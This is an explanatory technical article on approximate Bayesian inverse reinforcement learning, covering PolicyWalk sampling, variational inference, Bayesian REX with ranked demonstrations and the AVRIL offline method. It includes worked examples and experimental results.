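# Approximate Bayesian inference over reward functions at scale: variational and deep methods

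## Why infer a distribution over rewards, and why is it costly?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner watches a demonstrator, such as a driver or someone playing a video game, and tries to work out the demonstrator's goals. It represents these goals as a reward function, a numerical scoring of situations and actions under which the behaviour makes sense. The Bayesian version returns a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single best guess. Ramachandran and Amir set out this version in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), and its statistical core has hardly changed since. Most of the later work concerns computation, because the original algorithm has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it tries.

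### Rewards, policies and Q-values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decisions. It has states, actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state (in some papers it depends on the state alone, or also on the next state). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

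The Q-value Q*(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max over a' of Q*(s',a')]

An agent can step left or right in a corridor of three cells, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Each step that starts in the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, and all other steps give 0. Stepping right from the right-hand cell leaves the agent where it is. Staying there forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so stepping right from the middle cell is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stepping left from the middle cell and then coming back is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

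"Planning" or "solving the MDP" here means finding Q* for a given reward function. Q* appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so a planner usually starts from a guess, applies the right-hand side to every state and action, and repeats until the values converge. This is trivial in a corridor, but a video game has too many states to list, so planning there means training a neural network by reinforcement learning.

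### Many rewards, one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms for the inverse problem and called its main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

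Several plausible reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which the expert keeps returning to one state, where its action can lead back to that state or to either of two others. A high reward in any of these three states would explain the behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity can be described exactly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that two changes to a reward function always preserve the optimal policy. One is multiplying it by a positive constant. The other is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. The values of all actions available in a state therefore shift by the same amount, so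 their ranking doesn't change. In the corridor, setting Φ to 5 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere adds 4.5 to the reward for entering the middle from the left and subtracts 5 from the reward for leaving it. The new reward looks like it describes a quite different goal, but the optimal policy is the same.

More data of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much remains with infinite data. Even if we know the full policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator (defined below), who makes mistakes in a regular way, we can determine the reward only up to potential shaping and "S'-redistribution", which moves reward between possible next states while keeping its expected value. More ambiguity remains if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal.

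This ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is only to find an optimal policy for the same environment, since all the surviving candidates serve equally well. If the dynamics change, the candidates can have different optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, the data can leave the expected reward entirely unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, reduce the ambiguity.

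Real data sets are small, which adds a second, more ordinary kind of uncertainty. In one test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) gave the learner five demonstrations of five steps each on an 8 × 8 grid. The expert visited at most 25 of the 64 cells, so the learner had only indirect evidence about the rest.

One response is to add a tie-breaking rule. Ng and Russell prefer the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, and later methods prefer the one whose policy is most random while still matching the data. These methods have scaled well, and Bajgar and colleagues (2026) list applications in Google Maps and in self-driving cars in heavy traffic. But as Chan and van der Schaar (2021) argue in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tie-breaking rule can discard the true reward because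 it lacks the favoured property. Bayesian methods instead keep every candidate reward and weight each by its probability given the data.

### From demonstrations to a posterior

The weighting needs a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward would act. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes action a in state s with probability

p(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b))

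where the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality coefficient β sets how sharply the demonstrator prefers better actions. In the middle cell of the corridor, where the Q-values are 9 and 7.29, the demonstrator steps right 85% of the time at β = 1 and only 54% of the time at β = 0.1. Given the Q-values, the model treats each choice as independent, so the likelihood p(D|R) of a data set D is the product of these probabilities over all observed state-action pairs.

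Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with a prior p(R), which holds whatever the learner believed beforehand:

p(R|D) = p(D|R) p(R) / p(D)

The result is the reward posterior. Suppose the demonstrator steps right from the middle cell three times, with β = 1. The probability of these steps is 0.61 if the right-hand cell has reward 1, 0.0036 if the left-hand cell has it instead, and 0.125 if every reward is zero, which makes left and right equally likely. The posterior therefore still gives the degenerate all-zero solution some probability, but its odds relative to the right-hand hypothesis have fallen by a factor of almost five.

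Noise in the demonstrations also provides information about the reward's scale. Doubling the reward in the corridor does not change the optimal policy, but it raises the chance of stepping right from 85% to 97%. A learner can use this difference to tell the two rewards apart only if it knows β, because halving β would exactly cancel the doubling. This assumes the Boltzmann model. Skalse and colleagues caution that human demonstrations rarely fit that model perfectly, and computing the posterior exactly does not correct a wrong likelihood.

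The prior strongly affects the posterior when data are scarce. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward beforehand, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have negligible reward, and a Beta prior for goal-like problems in which a few states have high rewards. They also prove that, when the optimal policy is fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the reward with the highest posterior probability under a Laplacian prior. They do not recommend summarizing the posterior by that one reward, because a reward posterior typically has several separate peaks and the highest may represent the whole distribution poorly.

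### One step of PolicyWalk

Bayes' rule is hard to compute because its denominator, p(D), is an integral over every possible reward function, which has 64 dimensions for the 8 × 8 grid. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this integral by drawing samples from the posterior with a random walk. The walk needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points, and p(D) cancels in that ratio.

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves through a grid of reward vectors, each with one entry per state. It stores the current reward vector R and the optimal policy for R.

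1. Propose. Pick a neighbouring reward R̃ on the grid at random, which changes one state's reward by a small amount δ.
2. Plan. Work out what the current policy's Q-values would be under R̃. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, the policy is no longer optimal, and the algorithm runs policy iteration (alternately evaluating and improving a policy) to find the new optimum.
3. Score. Use the optimal Q-values to compute the likelihood of the demonstrations under R̃, and multiply by the prior.
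4. Accept or reject. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, p(R̃|D)/p(R|D)}; otherwise stay at R and count it again.

If the proposed reward is a fifth as probable as the current one, the walk moves there one time in five. This rule works because it makes moves between any two rewards R and R̃ equally frequent in both directions. The rate of moves from R to R̃ is proportional to p(R|D) × min{1, p(R̃|D)/p(R|D)}, which equals the smaller of the two posterior probabilities, and swapping R and R̃ gives the same value. In the long run, the walk therefore spends time at each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

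Step 2 takes the most computation. PolicyWalk reduces it by starting policy iteration from the old policy, which is usually close to optimal after a small change in the reward, and by skipping policy iteration when the old policy is still optimal. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, under a uniform prior, the walk gets within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps for N states, provided the largest allowed reward shrinks like 1/N. With β fixed, smaller rewards flatten the likelihood, so the guarantee covers demonstrators who look increasingly random as N grows. They call the condition no real restriction because rewards can be scaled back up afterwards, but rescaling preserves the optimal policy and not the likelihood. Their experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states.

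*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) also describes a trade-off in choosing the step size. Large steps mostly land on improbable rewards and are rejected, while small steps produce samples that barely differ from one another, so the walk needs many of them.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single posterior sample took more than 10 hours on an NVIDIA TITAN V graphics card for Atari games, where planning means training a reinforcement-learning agent. At 10 hours each, 100,000 sequential samples would take a million hours, or about 114 years.

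This number is only a rough estimate. Hardware has improved since 2020, several walks can run in parallel, and a warm start from the previous policy might save time, though Brown and colleagues warn that transfer between tasks does not reliably speed up reinforcement learning. But rejected proposals also need planning, which adds time. Even a hundredfold speed-up would leave more than a year of computing for one posterior. A training run that stops short of the optimum also returns the wrong Q-values, so the accept-or-reject step would depend on the quality of the training as well as the reward.

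### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the random walk with optimisation. It chooses a family of manageable distributions q(R), for example Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of the log-ratio between q and its target. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree:

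KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[log q(R)] − E_q[log p(R|D)]

The posterior is the very thing the learner lacks, so this is no use as it stands. Bayes' rule gives log p(R|D) = log p(D|R) + log p(R) − log p(D). Substituting and rearranging yields

log p(D) = { E_q[log p(D|R)] − KL(q ‖ prior) } + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The part in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It cannot exceed log p(D), the log of the "evidence", because the last term, the divergence of q from the posterior, is never negative. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO lowers that divergence by the same amount. The first term of the ELBO favors distributions that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalizes divergence from the prior.

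Plain variational inference still requires planning. Estimating E_q[log p(D|R)] means drawing rewards from q and finding the optimal Q-values for each. Improving q by gradient ascent is even harder, because it requires knowing how those Q-values change with the reward. Chan and van der Schaar call differentiating through the planner extremely impractical, because it means backpropagating through an entire training run, which gets longer as the environment gets more complex.

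Most of the methods in use today get around the planner in one of four ways.

- Replace the likelihood: Brown and colleagues score a reward by whether its predicted returns agree with a ranking of the demonstrations, which takes only addition.
- Learn an approximate posterior jointly with a policy: Chan and van der Schaar train one network for the reward distribution and another for the Q-values, and penalise disagreement between them.
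- Work in Q-values: Bajgar and colleagues (2024) sample Q-values and read the reward off them with the Bellman equation turned around (the inverse Bellman operator), a far cheaper calculation than planning.
- Use a cheap substitute for a posterior over the weights of a neural network that predicts reward, such as the disagreement among several separately trained copies.

### What an approximation has to preserve

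If run for long enough, MCMC draws samples from the exact posterior, whereas variational inference finds only the best approximation within its chosen family. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) note in *Variational Inference* that the method generally underestimates the posterior's variance. This happens because the divergence is an average under q, so it heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none but does not directly penalize leaving out a region that the posterior covers. The 2021 tutorial *An Introduction to Variational Inference* shows this for a target with two peaks, where q fits only one of them. In the four-state example above, q could similarly cover one of the three explanations and leave out the other two.

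How much this matters depends on which features of the posterior a user needs. A learner who only wants the highest expected return needs only the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy on average over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. A method could therefore get the posterior's spread badly wrong and still produce a good apprentice policy, so good task performance is weak evidence of a good posterior.

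The spread of the distribution matters when the learner has to know how far to trust that policy. A 90% credible interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time. If it is too narrow, the learner will act confidently in states where it has seen no demonstrations, and it will have no reason to request one there. Chan and van der Schaar, with medicine in mind, argue that cautious imitation needs a degree of confidence in the learned reward.

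Correlations also affect the spread. The return is the sum of the rewards along a path, so if ten rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, the return has a standard deviation of about 3.2 when they are independent and 10 when they are perfectly correlated. Q-values are particularly strongly correlated, because adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. Demonstrations therefore determine the differences between actions but give little information about the overall level. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) treat the resulting correlations as a basic property of MDPs.

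Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that an approximation that ignores correlations can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the variance of each variable, its precision (the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix), or the overall volume of the distribution. For Gaussians, the usual KL objective matches the precisions and makes the variances too small. With two variables of variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the fitted variance is 0.19, and an interval meant to hold 90% of the probability holds about 53%. Modelling the correlations does not always correct the variances. *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of single-peaked symmetric targets, the fit recovers the correlation matrix exactly, but the overall scale may still be off by a constant factor.

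The tails of the posterior are the hardest part to get right, and safety depends on them most. In the Atari game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues used their posterior to compare four partly trained policies with one that takes no actions and so survives until the emulator times out. The idle policy's true score was zero, but it had the highest predicted mean return, 102.5 against 57.6 for the best of the others, so a learner with only the mean reward would have picked it. But its value at risk (VaR), here the return at the boundary of the worst 5% of posterior rewards, was −1,557, against 31.5 for the best trained policy.

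## Can ranked demonstrations remove the need for planning?

Brown and colleagues (2020) computed the posterior behind those Beam Rider figures in minutes with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), an algorithm that never solves an MDP while it infers rewards. It can skip planning because its data are demonstrations of mixed quality, together with judgements about which ones are better. To test a reward function against such a judgement, the algorithm adds up the rewards along the two recorded trajectories and checks which total is higher.

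### T-REX: one reward from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) had already used rankings this way in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, though only to find a single reward function. They wanted a learner that could outperform its demonstrator. Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so a learner trained on poor demonstrations also performs poorly. Ranking those demonstrations adds information about what makes one better than another, and a reward function that explains the ranking may assign even higher reward to behavior better than the best demonstration.

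Their algorithm, Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), trains a neural network to assign a reward R(s) to each state. Its training objective is the preference likelihood, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Write R(τ) for the sum of the predicted rewards along trajectory τ. The probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is then

P(τ_i ≺ τ_j | R) = exp(β R(τ_j)) / [exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j))]

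This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two whole trajectories in place of the available actions and returns in place of Q-values. The coefficient β now sets how reliably the ranking follows the returns.

For each Atari game, the team collected 12 demonstrations from a reinforcement-learning agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by game score. The learner saw the ranking but not the scores. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train an image network, so for most games the team cut the demonstrations into snippets of 50 to 100 observations and trained on 6,000 pairs of snippets. Each snippet took the rank of its demonstration, which made some labels wrong, since a good game can contain a bad stretch. Policies trained on the inferred reward still beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, for example by 221 points to 32 in Breakout. In the eighth,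 Hero, the policy scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

*TROFI* (2025) applies the loss to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded data. The method trains the reward network on a ranking of some trajectories, then uses the network to label the whole data set with rewards.

### From one reward to a posterior

Bayesian REX multiplies the preference probabilities over all ranked pairs, uses the product as the likelihood p(D|R), and samples from the posterior by MCMC. This likelihood contains no Q-values, so Bayesian REX does not need PolicyWalk's planning step.

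This is still slow with a deep network. If a proposal can change any weight, the learner has to recompute the reward of every state in every demonstration for each proposal. For m demonstrations of length T and N proposals, the computation is O(mTN|R|), where |R| is the computation in one forward pass. Twelve demonstrations of 1,000 frames each and 200,000 proposals would need 2.4 billion forward passes.

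Brown and colleagues (2020) therefore train the network first and then freeze everything except its last layer. The frozen part turns each state into a vector of k learned features, φ(s), with k = 64 in the Atari experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w·φ(s), and the weights w are the only thing left to infer. The return of a trajectory becomes

R(τ) = Σ w·φ(s) = w·Σ φ(s) = w·Φ_τ

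where both sums run over the states in τ. The feature sum Φ_τ doesn't depend on w, so the algorithm computes it once per demonstration and stores it. The total cost falls to O(mT|R| + mkN). In the same example, that means 12,000 forward passes at the start and then 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications per proposal, plus the arithmetic for comparing the pairs.

Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a personal laptop, without using its graphics processor. That is three milliseconds per sample, compared with more than ten hours per sample for standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL). The five minutes exclude training the features and the reinforcement learning that turns an inferred reward into an apprentice policy, which ran for 50 million frames per reward. Planning is still necessary, but it happens after inference instead of during every inference step.

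### Where the features come from

A linear reward can only be as good as its features. The first version of the method, in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), took its features from networks that T-REX had already trained. For some games the resulting posterior was not much use for ranking policies, and Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings.

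The demonstrations contain thousands of frames, which offer far more to learn from than 66 labels. The 2020 version uses them in four self-supervised tasks, whose training targets come from the recordings themselves:

- Inverse dynamics: predict which action the player took between two successive states. A network can do this by following the player's own movements and ignoring everything else.
- Forward dynamics: predict the features of the next state from the current features and the action, five steps in a row. This requires information about short-term changes in the rest of the game.
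- Temporal distance: predict how many time steps separate two states of the same demonstration, which encourages features that track long-term progress.
- Autoencoding: reconstruct the input, a stack of four screen images, from the 64 features. This pushes the features to cover all aspects of the state.

The training loss is a weighted sum of these four terms and the T-REX ranking loss. Every task except the autoencoder applies a single layer to the features, so that they encode useful information in a form a linear reward can use. The inverse dynamics task needs the player's recorded actions, which T-REX does not require.

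Brown and colleagues (2020) also plotted the features over time. In the racing game Enduro, the player gains a point for passing a car and loses one when a car passes them. Some features rose when the player passed a car, and others fell when a car passed the player. In Space Invaders, the autoencoder's reconstructions tracked the enemy ships but seemed to leave out the player's ship, though the features may still have contained information about it.

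### One step of the sampler

The sampler keeps w at length 1. Otherwise, lengthening any weight vector that ranks all the pairs correctly would always raise the likelihood. The sampler proposes each new w by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to the current one and rescaling the result to length 1. In 64 dimensions this turns the vector by about 2 degrees. For Seaquest the team used a standard deviation of 0.05, which turns it by about 22 degrees. The sampler starts at a random point and runs for 200,000 steps. The team discards the first 5,000 as burn-in because they still depend on the starting point. Neighbouring samples are nearly identical, so the team keeps only every 20th of the rest, which leaves 9,750.

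Suppose two demonstrations have feature sums (2,1) and (1,3), the second ranks higher, and β = 1. The sampler's current weights, (0.6, 0.8), give the demonstrations returns of 2.0 and 3.0, so the likelihood of the ranking is 1/(1 + e^−1) = 0.731. The sampler proposes (0.8, 0.6), which gives returns of 2.2 and 2.6 and a likelihood of 0.599. With equal prior probabilities, it accepts the move with probability 0.599/0.731 = 0.82. The proposed weights also rank the demonstrations correctly, but the likelihood is lower because the gap between the returns is smaller.

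The prior is flat except for the condition that the lowest-ranked demonstration must have a non-negative return. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, but the text is clear.) This condition is meant to produce rewards that work well in reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues argue that it merely shifts the range of returns, because the ranking likelihood doesn't change under affine transformations of the reward. This isn't quite right, because adding a constant to the reward at every step affects comparisons between demonstrations of different lengths, and the condition can exclude rewards that fit well. In the example above, the weights (−0.6, 0.8) give returns of −0.4 and 1.8. Their likelihood is 0.90, the highest of the three, but the prior rules them out because the lower-ranked demonstration has a negative return.

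### Against standard Bayesian IRL

The two approaches can be compared directly on small problems, where planning takes little compute. Brown and colleagues generated 100 random 6 × 6 gridworlds with four binary features and true rewards linear in those features. Both algorithms used β = 50 and returned the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. The table gives the average policy loss, which is how much less return this policy earns under the true reward than the best possible policy.

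| Demonstrations supplied | Method | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Bayesian IRL | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Random, ranked | Bayesian REX | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Random | Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Random, ranked | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Optimal | Bayesian IRL | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
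| Optimal, ranked above random ones | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

In the top two rows, each method gets the kind of data it was designed for. Bayesian REX does badly with two demonstrations, which provide only one comparison. From ten demonstrations onward, where there are at least 45 comparisons, it matches Bayesian IRL, even though its demonstrations are just random wandering. However, the ranking came from the true reward and contained no errors.

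In the middle pair, both methods receive random demonstrations. Bayesian IRL doesn't use the ranking and assumes that the random demonstrator was nearly optimal, so extra data only add support for a false model, and the method's loss never falls much. A variant that accepts labels for good and bad demonstrations had a loss of 0.843 at best with 20 demonstrations, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

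Bayesian REX does worse than Bayesian IRL in the bottom pair, where all the demonstrations are optimal. Optimal demonstrations can't be ranked against each other, so the experimenters generated random trajectories and labelled them as worse. With two demonstrations, Bayesian REX does nearly as well, but with more its loss levels off at 0.034 while that of Bayesian IRL falls to 0.006. A likely reason is that very many reward functions score an expert above a random walk, so more examples of this kind do little to separate them.

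These tests supply the features ready-made and score only the policy for the mean reward, so they don't check the width of either posterior.

### Five Atari games

The Atari experiments used the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX, again with error-free rankings from the game score. The team then used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train policies on both the posterior mean reward and the MAP (maximum a posteriori) reward, which is the sample with the highest posterior probability. The scores for Bayesian REX are averages over 30 games.

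| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

The labels on the last two columns of the table above may be swapped. They follow the paper's main text, but two tables in its appendix print the same numbers with the mean and MAP labels reversed. Results from separate test games, also in the appendix, support the main text wherever the gap is large. The policy for the mean reward scored 497 in Enduro, 722 in Seaquest and 1,144 in Space Invaders, while the MAP policy scored 134, 607 and 928. The Beam Rider results support the reversed labels, but scores there vary by about 2,000 points from game to game, so the difference could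 easily be chance.

With the mean reward, Bayesian REX beats the best demonstration in all five games and beats T-REX in three of them. The comparison with T-REX doesn't isolate the effect of Bayesian inference. The T-REX scores are the best of three training runs. T-REX also applied a sigmoid to its rewards before reinforcement learning, whereas Bayesian REX left them unchanged, which Brown and Niekum had found to work better. Part of the improvement may come from that change.

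The case for the self-supervised tasks is also weaker than one might expect. Brown and colleagues (2020) trained features with the ranking loss only, with the four tasks only, and with both. Here are the results, taking the better of the mean and MAP policies in each case so that the swapped labels don't matter:

| Game | Ranking loss only | Self-supervised tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
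| Breakout | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

The ranking loss is clearly needed. Without it, the apprentice scores zero in Enduro and does worse in Beam Rider than the average demonstration. Adding the four tasks to it helps a lot in Beam Rider, hurts in Space Invaders, and makes little difference elsewhere. The 2019 version, with features from T-REX alone, reached higher best scores than the 2020 version in every game but Beam Rider, where it scored only 1,843, against 4,276 for the ranking-only features in the table. Smaller gaps therefore don't mean much, since two versions of much the same method differ by this much.

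Policies trained on T-REX's single reward function play about as well as those trained using posterior samples. The samples are more useful for putting bounds on a policy's return, which takes little computation when the reward is linear.

### What the posterior leaves out

Bayesian REX is fast, but it infers rewards from ranked trajectories instead of an expert's choices, so it does not approximate the posterior that PolicyWalk samples from. Each kind of evidence can provide information about the reward that the other can't. No number of demonstrations can reveal potential shaping, but a ranking can, because shaping can change the return of a finite trajectory by an amount that depends on the states it visits. An expert's choice of route is also evidence about the routes not taken, including places that appear in no recording, whereas a ranking only compares the trajectories it contains.

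Real rankings also contain mistakes. Brown, Goo and colleagues found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs when learning to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They then asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, collected six votes per pair, and dropped the ties. The majority vote agreed with the game score in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of eight games instead of seven. Bayesian REX can allow for mistakes through β, but the Atari experiments fix β at 1 and use no human rankings.

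The likelihood also counts some of the evidence more than once. If someone sorts 12 demonstrations from worst to best, many of the 66 pairwise preferences follow from the others, because if A ranks below B and B below C, A must rank below C. The likelihood multiplies all 66 as though each were a separate judgement, which probably makes the posterior too narrow.

#### Uncertainty about the features

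The sampler treats φ as known. If no combination of the 64 features captures something the demonstrator cares about, no posterior sample will reflect it, and the samples may all give the same wrong answer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds assume good pre-training, and they list detecting a missing feature as future work.

Restricting Bayesian inference to the last layer of a network is a common compromise. For regression, this is called the neural linear model, which *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) describes as a trade-off between tractability and expressiveness. According to *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), Ober and Rasmussen showed that such models mostly underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce. For classifiers, *BaCOUn* (2020) attributes this to features learned to separate two classes, which can define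 a boundary between the classes but not one around the data. Bayesian logistic regression on those features therefore cannot express uncertainty about inputs unlike any in the training set.

That result applies closely here because the preference likelihood with a linear reward is itself a logistic regression on the difference Φ_j − Φ_i between two feature sums. Reinforcement learning also tends to take the apprentice into states that the demonstrations never reached. The self-supervised tasks may help, since they produce features that do more than separate good play from bad, but the Atari scores don't test this.

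More recent evidence is more favorable to last-layer methods. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared a last-layer method with a linear approximation of the whole network on nine regression data sets, four image-classification tasks and a sentiment classifier built on the language model GPT-2. Neither was consistently better, and on the language task the last-layer version ran ten times faster. They suggest that a network's uncertainty lies in how it uses its features, not in the features themselves. But both methods start from the same trained network and stay close to it. Deep ensembles, whose members each learn their own features, did best in the image tests that included them.

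The most relevant test uses preferences. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, ran last-layer MCMC on 12 simulated control tasks with 68 preference labels each. It predicted unseen preferences about as well as their own method, a Kalman filter that updates a small subspace of the network's weights, and both did better than every other method in the comparison. It was also the slowest by a wide margin, at 780 minutes against 12, because it reruns the Markov chain after every new label. So frozen features need not be a handicap even with very few labels, at least when, as here, the test pairs come from the same data sets as the training pairs. The result may not carry over to the unfamiliar behaviour that reinforcement learning produces.

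#### The scale of the features

The width of the posterior also depends on the scale of the features, which nobody chose. The likelihood contains only the product β w·(Φ_j − Φ_i), and Bayesian REX fixes both β and the length of w at 1, so the size of the features determines how strongly each preference counts.

In the two-feature example, the weights (1, 0) give returns of 2 and 1 and so rank the demonstrations in the wrong order. Their likelihood is 0.269, and the correct weights (0.6, 0.8) are 2.7 times as probable. Multiplying every feature by 10 changes neither the set of possible optimal policies nor the evidence, but it makes the correct weights about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong ones. Longer demonstrations have a similar effect, because a feature sum grows with the number of frames.

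In the Atari experiments, the scale of the features depends on pre-training details such as the weight decay and the autoencoder's penalty term, which are unrelated to how reliable the rankings are. A different choice of β would widen or narrow the posterior, which would change every credible interval and worst-5% return computed from the samples.

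## Can one network learn the reward posterior while another imitates?

Bayesian REX needs ranked demonstrations, which many data sets lack. Hospital records show what the staff did for each patient, but rarely which of two patients received the better treatment. Researchers also cannot test a half-trained policy on patients. Chan and van der Schaar designed Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL) for data like these. It learns offline, from recorded states and actions alone, and keeps the Boltzmann-rational model of the demonstrator.

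### From the ELBO to two networks

The first of AVRIL's two networks is the reward encoder, with parameters φ. It takes a state (and an action, if the reward may depend on it) and outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian distribution over the reward there. One network covers every state, so the state space can be continuous and the reward doesn't have to be linear in hand-made features. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1 at every point. Chan and van der Schaar describe it as a Gaussian process, a prior over whole functions, but the final objective compares the encoder's output with the prior one point at a time, so it leaves out any correlation between rewards in different states.

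With the Boltzmann likelihood filled in, the ELBO is

F(φ) = E_q[ Σ log ( exp(β Q_R(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_R(s,b)) ) ] − KL(q_φ(R) ‖ p(R))

where Q_R stands for the Q-values that belong to a sampled reward R. These Q-values are the obstacle, because improving φ by gradient ascent would mean differentiating through the planner, and so through a whole training run, for every sampled reward.

AVRIL avoids this with a second network, Q_θ, which outputs the Q-values directly and trains alongside the encoder instead of from scratch for each reward. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this step "theoretically suspect". Q-values belong to one reward function, so a single Q-network can't represent a distribution of rewards. They accept a policy that reflects the expected reward instead.

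If the two networks had nothing in common, Q_θ would simply copy the demonstrator and the encoder would return the prior. The link between them is the implied reward. For a recorded step in which the demonstrator took action a in state s, arrived in s' and then took a', it is

δ = Q_θ(s,a) − γ Q_θ(s',a')

This is the Bellman equation turned around, with the demonstrator's actual next action in place of the best one, so the calculation needs no model of the environment. AVRIL requires the encoder to give these implied rewards a reasonably high probability: the average of −log q_φ(δ) must stay below a threshold ε. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constraint into a third term of the objective:

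F(φ,θ) = Σ [ log B_θ(a|s) − KL(q_φ(R(s,a)) ‖ p(R(s,a))) + λ log q_φ(δ) ]

The sum runs over the recorded steps, and B_θ(a|s) is the Boltzmann probability computed from Q_θ. In a true constrained problem, ε would determine the consistency weight λ. In practice, the user picks λ directly and ε is no longer needed.

### The training loop

1. Draw a mini-batch of b recorded steps (s, a, s', a') from the n in the data set.
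2. Run the Q-network on s and s' to get the action probabilities and the implied reward of each step. Run the encoder to get μ and σ².
3. Add up the three terms over the mini-batch and multiply by n/b, which estimates the sum over the whole data set.
4. Move φ and θ together by one gradient step, and repeat until convergence.

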